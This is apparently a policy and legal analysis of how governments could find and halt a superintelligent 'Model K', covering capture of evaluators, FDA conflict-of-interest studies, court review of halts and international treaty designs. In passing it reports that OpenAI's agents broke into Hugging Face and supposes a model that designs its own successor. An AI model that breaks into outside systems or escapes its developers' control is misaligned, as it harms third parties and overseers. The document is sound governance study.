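Later studies have not settled how common capture is. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common included contentious readings of existing law and the argument that regulation stifles innovation. But news articles mostly report attempts at influence, and someone with no stake in the industry can sincerely believe that a regulation stifles innovation.

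Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI to see whether companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The team found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of capture.

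That helps an agency writing general rules, but it helps less in a single case. The evidence about K would be in the developer's own files, which no university could cite in a public comment. Frontier AI has all the conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists as making an industry prone to capture: rapid innovation, a wide gap in knowledge between companies and regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands.

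Khan saw the danger in the tests themselves, arguing that a neutral statute resting on benchmarks written by industry is in effect an industry regime. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its measures of recursive self-improvement with the developers, using figures they supply. Even a panel with no conflicts of interest could then apply a test whose threshold K's developer had helped make easy to stay below.

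### How financial ties affected votes on drugs

The best evidence on whether ties to companies change experts' votes comes from the FDA's advisory committees. Before deciding on a difficult drug, the agency often asks a committee of outside doctors and scientists to vote on it in public. Many members have worked for drug companies, including the one seeking approval.

In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high as for members with no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of supporting the sponsor, these ratios would imply chances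 of about 60% and 83%.

*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2016) found that members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. Their odds ratio for supporting the sponsor was 1.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members who had received honoraria from both sides were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties.

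Other researchers have found smaller effects or none. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, the campaign group Public Citizen studied 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004 and found a weak link between some kinds of conflict and voting, but calculated that excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021) examined 476 votes on drugs for digestive diseases and found no significant link. But only 33 of those votes came from members with ties to the sponsor. The estimated odds ratio was 1.18, with a range from 0.56 to 2.39, so the study can't rule out an effect as large as Pham-Kanter's.

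Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, described a different approach by two scholars at George Mason University, who reasoned that if conflicts distorted a committee's decision, the result would surprise investors in the drug company. Committees with conflicted members made up most of the sample but produced only 42% of the surprising approvals. This suggests that the conflicts had little effect, but investors who knew about them may already have allowed for them in the share price.

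Committee members with an exclusive tie to a company probably do vote more favorably for it, though this changes few committee decisions. It is less clear that the tie causes the vote, since a company may simply invite people who already like its drugs onto its boards. The former staffer in the 2024 interviews said that AI companies similarly support people who already agree with them. If so, making an expert sell shares in K's developer would remove the financial interest without changing the expert's opinion.

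The drug studies may also understate the problem with K. An experienced cardiologist can easily have worked for half a dozen competing companies, which seems to cancel out much of the bias. An AI researcher is more likely to have worked closely with only one or two. A vote on K could also be close enough for one or two friendly members to decide it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. METR published a detailed report in late August, and about a month later OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

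Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In their letter to the company's safety committees, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They denied being the source of a leak to the press. They also warned that if conduct that was normal one month could end a career the next, nobody at OpenAI would know what was allowed.

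OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that the fired safety researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that it can't do its work without a high degree of trust. Its public statement did not specify the policy or the information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also sent staff an internal memo.

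Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. If the researchers handed over secrets without permission, most companies would have taken action, and developers who can't control what information leaves the company will resist admitting evaluators at all. If Korbak gave METR only what its investigation needed, OpenAI punished him for cooperating.

Either way, METR had depended for its information on someone the company could dismiss. The next employee in that position has a good reason to check every answer with a lawyer first. An evaluator asking about K might then get slower and less complete answers, without knowing what was missing. The evaluator would also find it hard to quit in protest, because it could then no longer observe K at all. METR did agree to new work at OpenAI in November, so the relationship continued.

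Whistleblower protection, which both OpenAI and Anthropic support, might not have helped Korbak. Their proposals protect people who report concerns or violations to the authorities. By his own account, he was answering an evaluator's questions, not reporting anything. A superintelligence law could also protect such answers by letting named employees answer any question within an evaluator's remit and sending disputes about secrets to the deciding body. The developer would lose some control over its secrets, so the evaluators would need strict confidentiality rules.

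### Disclosure, recusal, divestment and cooling-off periods

Disclosure takes little effort and excludes nobody, but it works only if the form covers the right ties. FDA committees include representatives of patients and consumers, who seldom take money from drug companies themselves. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) found that at 38% of 234 meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At about 11% of meetings, the group had taken money from the sponsor of the drug under review. Representatives often did not disclose these ties at the meeting. The section of the FDA's form that covers them, "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form. An AI panel's form should cover free computing, early access to models, the funders of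 a member's employer and any recent job applications.

Recusal means that a member with a conflict sits out the case. American law makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in a matter that affects their own finances, unless they get a waiver or fall under an exemption. The FDA generally disqualifies a committee member with more than $50,000 at stake, even when it badly needs that member's expertise. On its digestive diseases committee, members with conflicts cast about a third of the votes before 2006 and no more than about a tenth in each period afterwards, so such rules probably reduce conflicts, though they can also exclude the people who know the subject best.

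Article 68 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to choose experts for its scientific panel who are independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not seek or take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests. The AI Office must manage conflicts as they arise. "Any provider of AI systems" is very broad, since it could cover a professor whose small company sells software to hospitals. The Commission still recruited 60 experts, but they advise and send alerts, which takes less time than testing a model like K every day.

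Recusal could also interfere with the panel's voting rule, which requires a majority of the members to issue an alert. If recused members still counted towards the total, each recusal would have the same effect as a vote against the alert. With 20 of the 60 members recused from a case about one company, 31 of the remaining 40, or more than three-quarters, would have to agree.

Experts can also stay if they sell their shares, but divestment can be expensive, especially if the company is private and buyers are hard to find. American officials who must sell can defer the tax on their gains, but this relief doesn't cover the part-time "special government employees" who sit on most federal advisory panels. Congress could extend it to them at little cost.

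A cooling-off period makes people wait between working for a developer and judging its system, or between judging the system and working for the developer. An American official who worked on K's case could never represent the developer to the government about it, but could take a job with the developer straight away. A two-year ban on such jobs would do more than any other measure here to address the influence of career hopes. It would put off some of the best candidates, because few researchers want to promise to give up frontier work for two years. Requiring a wait before people can serve as judges has another drawback, since someone who left a developer two years ago has never worked with anything like K.

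### How strict exclusion shrinks the pool

Suppose a country has 200 people competent to judge K, and the law applies each exclusion in turn. The numbers are invented, and each row counts only the people it newly excludes.

| Rule | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| No current employees of any developer | 90 | 110 |
| No shares or options in any developer | 30 | 80 |
| No research money or free computing from any developer | 25 | 55 |
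| No job at any developer in the past two years | 10 | 45 |
| No public stand for or against a pause | 15 | 30 |

If one in three of the remaining 30 would take the job and could get a security clearance, ten people would be left. That is enough for a panel of nine and one alternate, with nobody left to run the tests. The ten would also tend to be people who have never worked with a frontier model, so they would rely more on what the developer told them, even though the rule was meant to make the panel independent.

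A milder rule would still exclude all current employees but let shareholders stay if they sold their shares. It would count research money and past jobs only if they came from K's own developer, and would require people to disclose their public positions but not exclude anyone for them. If half the shareholders refused to sell, and the other ties were spread evenly over five developers, 88 people would remain and about 29 would serve. Pham-Kanter found no detectable bias among members with ties to competitors, which gives this approach some support. But the drug companies' rivals seldom gained as much from a single vote as K's rivals might, so it would be wise to limit the number of members from any one rival.

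The White House reportedly forced out CAISI's new director over his past work at Anthropic, which may be a case of the strict approach in practice. Khan considers a revolving door "close to unavoidable" for a body that has to hire from the frontier laboratories, and she would manage it with recusal rules, firewalls and cooling-off periods.

### Who picks and pays the evaluator

Rules about individuals don't help much if the developer can choose who examines K. In its June framework, Anthropic warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the least demanding and most lenient evaluators. It suggested that government agencies rate evaluators on published criteria, such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, especially in high-stakes cases. Evaluators would have to certify their independence, which could include disclosing their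 funding, shares, board seats and past jobs. A common industry fund could pay them. These proposals are sensible, and Anthropic would be subject to them itself, but the framework offers most of them as options.

ARI would bring private verifiers in gradually, separately for each kind of risk:

- In phase one, government examiners do all the work.
- In phase two, which begins once an official certifies that enough accredited verifiers exist, the government and a verifier of the developer's choice each examine the developer.
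- In phase three, the developer chooses one verifier and the government assigns another.

Having the government pick a second verifier at random would make it harder for a developer to obtain only lenient assessments. Suppose two of the four accredited verifiers are lenient, and the developer, free to choose the first, hires one of them. If the government then picked the second at random from the other three, the chance that both were lenient would be one in three. ARI would also investigate any marked difference between the two assessments, so a lenient verifier would risk losing its accreditation whenever a strict one examined the same model.

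Random assignment has drawbacks. The assigned verifier may know little about biology when biology is the concern. Each new team needs weeks to learn the developer's systems and adds to the number of people who know K's secrets. ARI's requirement to rotate verifiers and government teams regularly increases both the time spent learning and the number of people who know the secrets.

Under ARI's plan, developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, so K's developer would not pay any verifier directly. The plan would also cap the share of a verifier's income that comes from any one developer. With so few developers, the cap can't be very low. If there were five and the cap were 15%, a verifier could earn at most 75% of its income from examining them and would have to find the rest elsewhere. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market. Pooled funding doesn't affect access,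 since a verifier would still need K's developer to answer its questions.

Khan questioned whether private verifiers are necessary. Governments usually turn to them when there is too much work for officials, and with about five frontier laboratories that isn't obviously the case. Government testing might be quicker to set up, and harder to capture because the company being tested wouldn't be paying the testers. But the testers could still leave for jobs in the industry.

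ARI proposes that the government permanently conduct some of the examinations in every area of risk, even if a good private market develops, so that officials can repeat a verifier's work and judge its quality. That seems worth the money for K. Government testers are more exposed to pressure from the president, and private testers are more exposed to pressure from the developer, so a false result from either would be easier to spot if both tested K separately.

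## What the courts would allow and how they would review a finding

The developer of Model K would almost certainly challenge a halt in court. It could argue that Congress had no right to hand the decision to officials, or that the officials had decided badly. American judges very rarely accept the first argument but quite often accept the second.

### How much Congress may hand over

The US Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress, which may not delegate it. But Congress may let officials fill in the details of a law if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. Judges look for a general policy and limits on the officials' power. They expect more guidance when the power could affect the whole economy than when it covers a narrow technical matter.

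The latest major challenge to a delegation by Congress failed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the commission (FCC) to collect "sufficient" money from telecommunications companies to subsidise services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A non-profit group argued that this let the agency set a tax of any size. The Court held, by six votes to three, that "sufficient" set both a minimum and a maximum, because the FCC could raise only what the programmes needed. According to a Harvard Law Review comment on the case, also titled *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court has struck down statutes for delegating too much only twice, both in 1935. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, suggested that the justices are losing interest in reviving the nondelegation doctrine because they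 have found other ways to restrain agencies.

The courts would therefore probably uphold a law that described superintelligence and the danger it posed. Justice Kavanaugh wrote separately that he would worry more about giving power to officials the president can't fire, but few such officials remain after this year's removal cases.

A separate rule limits delegation to private bodies. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. The Court upheld the FCC's scheme because a private company only prepared the forecasts and the commission decided whether to use them. It didn't matter how readily the commission approved them. Officials could similarly rely on a licensed verifier's report about K, but a law that automatically halted K on the verifier's finding would be much easier to challenge in court.

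### Touby and the power to create crimes

A ban on superintelligence would also send people to prison, and officials would decide part of what counts as the crime. The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Touby v. United States* (1991). Daniel and Lyrissa Touby had a home laboratory for making Euphoria, a drug the DEA had placed in Schedule I by temporary order. They conceded that "imminent hazard to the public safety" was an intelligible principle, but argued that Congress must give more specific guidance when officials' rules create crimes.

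The Court unanimously upheld their convictions without deciding whether that was so. It held that the findings, factors and notice Congress required for a temporary order gave enough guidance either way. The Court also saw no constitutional problem in letting the Attorney General both schedule a drug and prosecute people for making it.

The Act barred direct challenges to a temporary order, which under the time limits then in force could mean a wait of up to 18 months. The Court accepted this partly because a defendant could still challenge the order at trial. Justice Marshall, in a concurrence that Justice Blackmun joined, considered that opportunity essential. But a challenge at trial would be of little use to K's developer, which would have to defy the halt and risk prison to get a hearing. A superintelligence law should let the developer challenge the order directly and immediately.

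### Two draft clauses

Neither of these clauses comes from a real bill. A 90-day power like this one would probably survive:

> The Secretary may halt an AI system for up to 90 days after finding in writing that it outperforms human specialists in most of the twenty fields in Schedule 1, and that a halt is necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The Secretary must first consider the technical agency's report, the system's access to outside networks, and any less restrictive measure. The developer may challenge the order in a federal court of appeals.

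An open-ended power would be at risk:

> The Secretary may prohibit any activity involving artificial intelligence that the Secretary considers contrary to the long-term interests of humanity. Anyone who violates a prohibition may be imprisoned for up to 20 years. No court may review a prohibition.

A judge can compare the Secretary's finding under the 90-day clause with the list of fields and the agency's report, but the open-ended clause provides almost nothing for comparison. Vague wording alone might not invalidate the open-ended clause, because the Supreme Court has upheld powers to license broadcasters in the "public interest" and to recover "excessive profits" from military contractors. But the clause would also reach nearly every business in the country, create serious crimes and shut out the courts. A defendant could also argue that the clause was too vague to give fair warning of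 what was illegal.

Judges might well read the open-ended clause narrowly to avoid striking it down, as they did with the workplace safety statute in the Benzene case. The Secretary could then discover during an emergency that the clause allowed much less than Congress intended.

### New uses of old statutes

Under the major questions doctrine, officials have a power of vast economic or political importance only if Congress clearly grants it. The doctrine is mainly a risk for officials who stretch an old law to cover a new problem.

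The U.S. Supreme Court most recently considered the major questions doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), in which six justices held that a 1977 emergency powers law did not let the president impose tariffs. Only three of the six relied on the doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for those three, rejected an exception for emergency statutes. He also rejected the argument that tariffs should be exempt because they affect foreign affairs, though he accepted that Congress may intend to give the president more freedom over other foreign and security matters. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The three dissenters would have made an exception for foreign affairs.

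It is therefore unclear whether the doctrine would apply to AI measures that the government defends on national security grounds. An order like June's against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which relied on export law, could test this. A new statute that expressly let officials halt a superintelligence would mostly avoid the problem. But the department administering it could still face the problem later if, for example, it used a loose phrase in the definition to shut down ordinary models across the industry.

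### The meaning of the word and the facts about the model

If the delegation is lawful, judges review the finding itself. They can set it aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if the agency relied on factors Congress didn't want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is implausible. Judges are not supposed to ask whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

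Courts are stricter about what a statute means. For forty years, American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a practice called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now choose the best reading themselves, though an agency's expertise may help persuade them. Congress can still expressly let an agency define a term, and judges then check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned sensibly.

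Courts are most lenient when they review an agency's scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation, although no permanent store existed. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption. It noted that the commission had acknowledged the uncertainty, and said that judges should generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science". *Loper Bright* did not change this, because it concerned the meaning of statutes.

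A finding that K is superintelligent would combine several kinds of question.

| Question about K | Kind of question | How closely a judge would look |
|---|---|---|
| Do five branches of mathematics count as five domains? | Meaning of the statute | Would decide afresh, unless Congress let the agency define "domain" |
| Did K beat the specialists in chemistry? | Fact | Would accept the finding if substantial evidence supports it |
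| Could an engineer easily modify K to cross the threshold? | Scientific prediction | Would defer heavily if the agency has the expertise and explains itself |
| Is a halt better than a restricted licence? | Policy | Would check that the agency considered the alternative and gave reasons |

The case could depend on whether mathematics counts as one domain or several. If the statute says only "most domains", the agency may have excellent scientific reasons for counting the branches separately and still lose because a judge reads "domains" differently. Congress could prevent this by listing the domains or authorising the agency to list them in a rule. The agency would also have to follow any testing guidance it had published. Financial regulators lost MetLife's case partly because they had departed from their own guidance.

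### A court's review of a finding about Anthropic

In early 2026 the government made a formal finding against an AI company when Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Both actions came after Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 August, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, including that the government had punished it for its speech. She barred the government from enforcing the measures, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

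The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. The department argued that Anthropic's restrictive contract terms met this definition. Lin read the law as covering covert acts and hacking, not open disagreement over a contract. The government then asked for deference in words very similar to those of *Baltimore Gas*. Lin replied that even with the greatest deference, the government had shown no reason to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage anything.

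The factual basis was also weak. The department's whole analysis was a four-page memorandum, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic explained that it can't access a model once the military has deployed it, and the government stopped defending the claim. An official could have corrected this mistake by showing the company the memorandum beforehand.

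The department also broke its own rules. The law required a reasoned finding that milder measures would not work, but Hegseth had only asserted that they would not. The under secretary for intelligence should have written the risk assessment, but the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The day after the designation became final, the same under secretary emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

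K's developer would find it far harder to beat in court an agency that had tested K for a month, shown the developer its results, answered the objections and explained its doubts. The ruling is more useful as a warning to governments that they can't announce a conclusion and then assemble the evidence.

### Whether the halt applies during the appeal

Anthropic challenged a related designation, made under a different statute, in the federal appeals court in Washington and asked the judges to suspend it while they considered the case. They refused on 8 April, in a decision reprinted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Judges deciding such a request weigh the company's chance of winning, the irreparable harm it would suffer in the meantime, the harm a suspension would do to the government, and the public interest.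 The panel accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover its losses even if it won. But it thought a contained financial loss to one company mattered less than interfering with military purchasing during a war.

Less than two weeks earlier, Lin had temporarily blocked the measures in the case before her. The appeals court did agree to expedite its case, and it heard argument in May. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) described the judges as doubtful of Anthropic's case.

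With K, either answer could settle the matter before the appeal is decided. If the halt stays in force, a small developer may run out of money while it waits. Lin's judgment came almost six months after the designation, which is quick for a federal court, but K could be outdated by then. If the judges suspend the halt, K could design its successor or someone could steal its weights, and winning the appeal would then achieve very little for the government. A court that took the danger seriously would probably leave the halt in place.

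A judge could suspend only part of the halt, letting the developer keep serving existing customers but forbidding further training and any use of K for AI research. Congress could also promise compensation to a developer that wins its case. The developer's losses would then be recoverable, which would weaken the argument for suspending the halt. Officials would also have a reason to be careful, though compensation for wrongly stopping a leading model could be enormous.

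### Secret evidence

Some of the evidence about K would be withheld from the public because it contains the developer's trade secrets. Courts routinely handle this with sealed filings and orders that limit who may read them. Courts would find it much harder to handle evidence that the government keeps from the developer, such as the questions in a classified hacking test.

Unless the government can show a particular need for urgency, it must normally warn a company before labelling it a national security risk, disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company reply in writing. Lin drew this rule from appeals court decisions on foreign terrorist organisations and on Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. In the terrorism cases, judges have read classified material without showing it to the other side. But if a judge did the same with K's test results, nobody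 would be there to point out an error such as testing the wrong version of the model.

Congress could let lawyers and scientists with security clearances examine the material on the developer's behalf, but they couldn't discuss it with the engineers who know K best. In a criminal trial, the judge can approve a summary of classified evidence if the defendant can still mount a fair defence. If no summary would allow that, prosecutors may have to reveal the evidence or drop the charge. A secret threshold may therefore work for a short halt but would make convictions very difficult.

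### Suing an agency that does nothing

American courts can order an agency to make a decision that it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. They consider the length of the delay, whether Congress set a deadline, whether health is at stake and what other work the agency has. These suits can be slow. In 2017 a federal appeals court gave the EPA 90 days to propose new limits on lead in household dust, eight years after the agency had granted a petition for them. A judge can order the agency to decide but cannot tell it what to find.

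A developer whose model must stay off until the agency rules can easily show that delay harms it. People who want a model stopped are in a weaker position because they must show that the delay causes them a concrete injury. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously turned away doctors who opposed an abortion drug that they neither used nor prescribed. Courts also rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce the law against someone. Lawsuits would therefore tend to speed up decisions to clear models more than decisions to halt them. Congress could partly correct this by requiring the agency to answer petitions by a fixed date. States might be best placed to sue, since Massachusetts won a case in 2007 over the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases.

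### Going to court before the halt or after it

One of Anthropic's options would require the agency to sue for any remedy. This has an advantage for fines, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that defendants have a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for fraud. For imminent catastrophic risks, Anthropic suggests either a fast-tracked lawsuit or a provisional remedy that officials must reverse after a set period unless a court upholds it.

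ARI would let officials halt K before going to court. They would then have to go to court within the 72-hour limit, with substantial evidence of "present or imminent severe harm". Either side could presumably appeal.

Substantial evidence is a fairly low standard, but ARI's test sets a demanding requirement for harm. Suppose K scores above human specialists in most fields and has done nothing wrong. The government would have excellent evidence of K's ability but very little that severe harm was imminent, so a judge could accept every test result and still lift the order. Judges also normally apply the substantial evidence standard to a full record that an agency has built over months, whereas after three days they might have a few sworn statements and a table of scores.

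Anthropic's framework doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. The ordinary civil standard, "more likely than not", could be easy to meet if Congress also adopted Anthropic's limit on the agency's discretion, because the judge might only have to find that an evaluator had reported a significant risk.

For a superintelligence law, an immediate order from ARI seems better for the first days, and a lawsuit seems better for anything permanent, such as destroying K's weights. In deciding whether the emergency order is justified, the court should then test for a serious risk that K has crossed the threshold, not for imminent harm.

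### Britain and the European Union

British judges can't strike down an Act of Parliament for giving a minister too much power. They can quash regulations or orders that go beyond the Act, that no reasonable minister could have made, or that the minister made unfairly. They give officials wide latitude on scientific questions, as the Court of Appeal did in 2016 with the Environment Agency's predictions about salmon stocks.

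UK courts are less lenient when a minister singles out one company without warning. In 2009 the Treasury shut Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, out of Britain's financial markets because of Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court quashed the order in 2013, partly because the Treasury had not let the bank make its case first. The judges read secret evidence in a closed hearing and found afterwards that they had not needed it. In such hearings a special advocate with a security clearance argues for the excluded party, but generally can't discuss the secret material with that party.

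EU legislators must settle the essential elements of a law themselves, so they would probably have to put the core definition of superintelligence in the legislation. Courts allow wide discretion on complex scientific questions but check that the evidence is accurate and supports the conclusion. In 1998 the EU banned an antibiotic in animal feed although its scientific committee saw no immediate risk. The drug company Pfizer sued, but a judge refused to suspend the ban during the case, and the court upheld it in 2002. The court held that EU institutions may reject their experts' opinion only for reasons of at least equal scientific quality. The European Commission would presumably have to meet that standard if it overruled its scientific panel on K.

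If the Commission failed to make a decision the law required, a challenger could call on it to act, then sue if it did not respond within two months. Member states and the European Parliament can sue without showing that the delay has harmed them, so they could do so on behalf of people who did not know about K.

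## International bodies and technical secretariats

If a national agency halts Model K, a foreign developer a few months behind can carry on, and may hire some of K's engineers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. The UK bill's duty to seek a treaty presumably reflects the same worry.

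States that distrust one another can't solve this by announcing their findings to each other. Chinese officials would suspect CAISI of protecting an American company if it cleared K, and would suspect a trade measure if it found that a Chinese model was superintelligent. Each government would want to see the evidence for itself, but the evidence on a leading model includes methods its rivals want to copy. No international police force can make a great power switch off a data centre, so a finding works mainly by persuading other governments to act.

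In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The new body would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment above some threshold of capability or compute. Their post left the design to others, and two proposals from 2025 are much more detailed.

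### The draft agreement against premature superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. Their draft defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that any AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors therefore have to measure compute instead of intelligence. Scher and colleagues would have preferred limits based on ability, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training.

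| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report with code and data, approved techniques only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 | Prohibited |

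Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so a hobbyist could not easily break the ban by accident or in secret.

A secretariat called the Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and keep the list of approved techniques. It could also pause a run, or a class of runs, that showed worrying abilities. An Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China, would oversee the secretariat. The council would appoint the secretariat's director-general for four years, renewable once, and could dismiss that person early. It would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the secretariat's decisions.

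The director-general could change the compute limits at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. The approval requirement matters because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, threefold each year by an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, after four years a limit of 10^24 would allow a model that would have needed 81 times as much compute at the start. The draft tries to slow this by restricting research into better training methods. If that failed, either government could keep the old limit in place by withholding its consent.

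A state with a complaint against another would notify that state, the director-general and the council. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then gather more evidence, order an inspection and decide whether there was a violation. Its remedies would include closer monitoring, the surrender of chips, a call for sanctions and a recommendation of "protective actions", which range from sabotage by hacking to air strikes.

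Under this plan, Model K's developer could keep running K if it had finished training the model before the agreement took effect. The secretariat might never test K, because the draft's evaluations cover models trained within the limits. Deploying a superintelligence would violate the agreement, but only the council could find that K was one, and the United States could veto that finding. The draft dates from 2025, when it was not obvious that running existing models brought superintelligence much closer. Running K plainly would, because K designed its developer's next training run. Scher and colleagues warned that if governments waited too long, controls on running models would become necessary and harder to enforce.

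### The conditional AI safety treaty

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose letting development continue until somebody finds a serious danger. They reviewed earlier treaty proposals and chose not to fix a compute threshold themselves. The lowest thresholds in those proposals ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Under their plan, government AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it.

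The institutes or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. The institutes would have to be convinced that the model did not pose an unacceptable risk, such as loss of human control, other malfunctions or malicious use. If they determined that the risk was unacceptable, the states in the treaty would have to ensure that development of that model paused. Private auditors could check the developer's security and management, and the institutes could demand a safety case.

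This treaty would suit K better, because its criterion is the model's danger and it allows testing before training ends. Ideally, it would also cover military models. But Scholefield and colleagues do not define "unacceptable" or say how to resolve a disagreement between institutes. If the British institute wanted K paused and the American one didn't, each could claim to have applied the treaty correctly.

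They also note that an institute may be able to do the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, so the others would need to recognise its results. American officials would then judge K and Chinese officials would judge K's rivals, which would revive the distrust the treaty was meant to overcome. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations with similar functions. The American institute has since changed its name twice and lost several leaders. Joint teams could help, but the developer would have to give foreign officials access to its most valuable secrets.

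### The IAEA and Iran

The IAEA has decades of experience making findings that the states concerned oppose. Inspectors check a country's declared nuclear material and report to the director-general, who reports to the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member states and decides most questions by a simple majority of votes cast. If it finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it can call for a remedy and report the matter to the UN Security Council, the only body that can order every state to impose sanctions.

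Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board can act without proof that a country is building a bomb if the agency is "not able to verify" that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. A country that keeps inspectors out can't benefit from the resulting lack of evidence. The Scher draft has a similar rule for chips, which must be switched off if the secretariat can't get enough assurance about how their owner is using them.

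At the end of May 2025 the IAEA's director-general, Rafael Grossi, reported that Iran had not credibly explained nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. On 12 June the agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance, its first such finding against the country in almost twenty years. Nineteen states voted in favour, three (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) voted against, eleven abstained and two did not vote. The resolution deferred a report to the Security Council.

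Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. Israel had prepared the operation long before the vote, so the finding probably didn't cause the attack, though Iranian officials accused the agency of paving the way for it. Grossi said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. The Board's finding concerned cooperation and undeclared material, but many people could easily mistake it for a finding about a bomb. If a council declared K's developer "non-compliant", governments might likewise treat a failure to disclose as proof of superintelligence.

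In early July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors left the country. They could no longer verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which they had measured regularly until the attacks. An AI inspectorate would also depend on continued access, and it might lose access to K after a finding against K.

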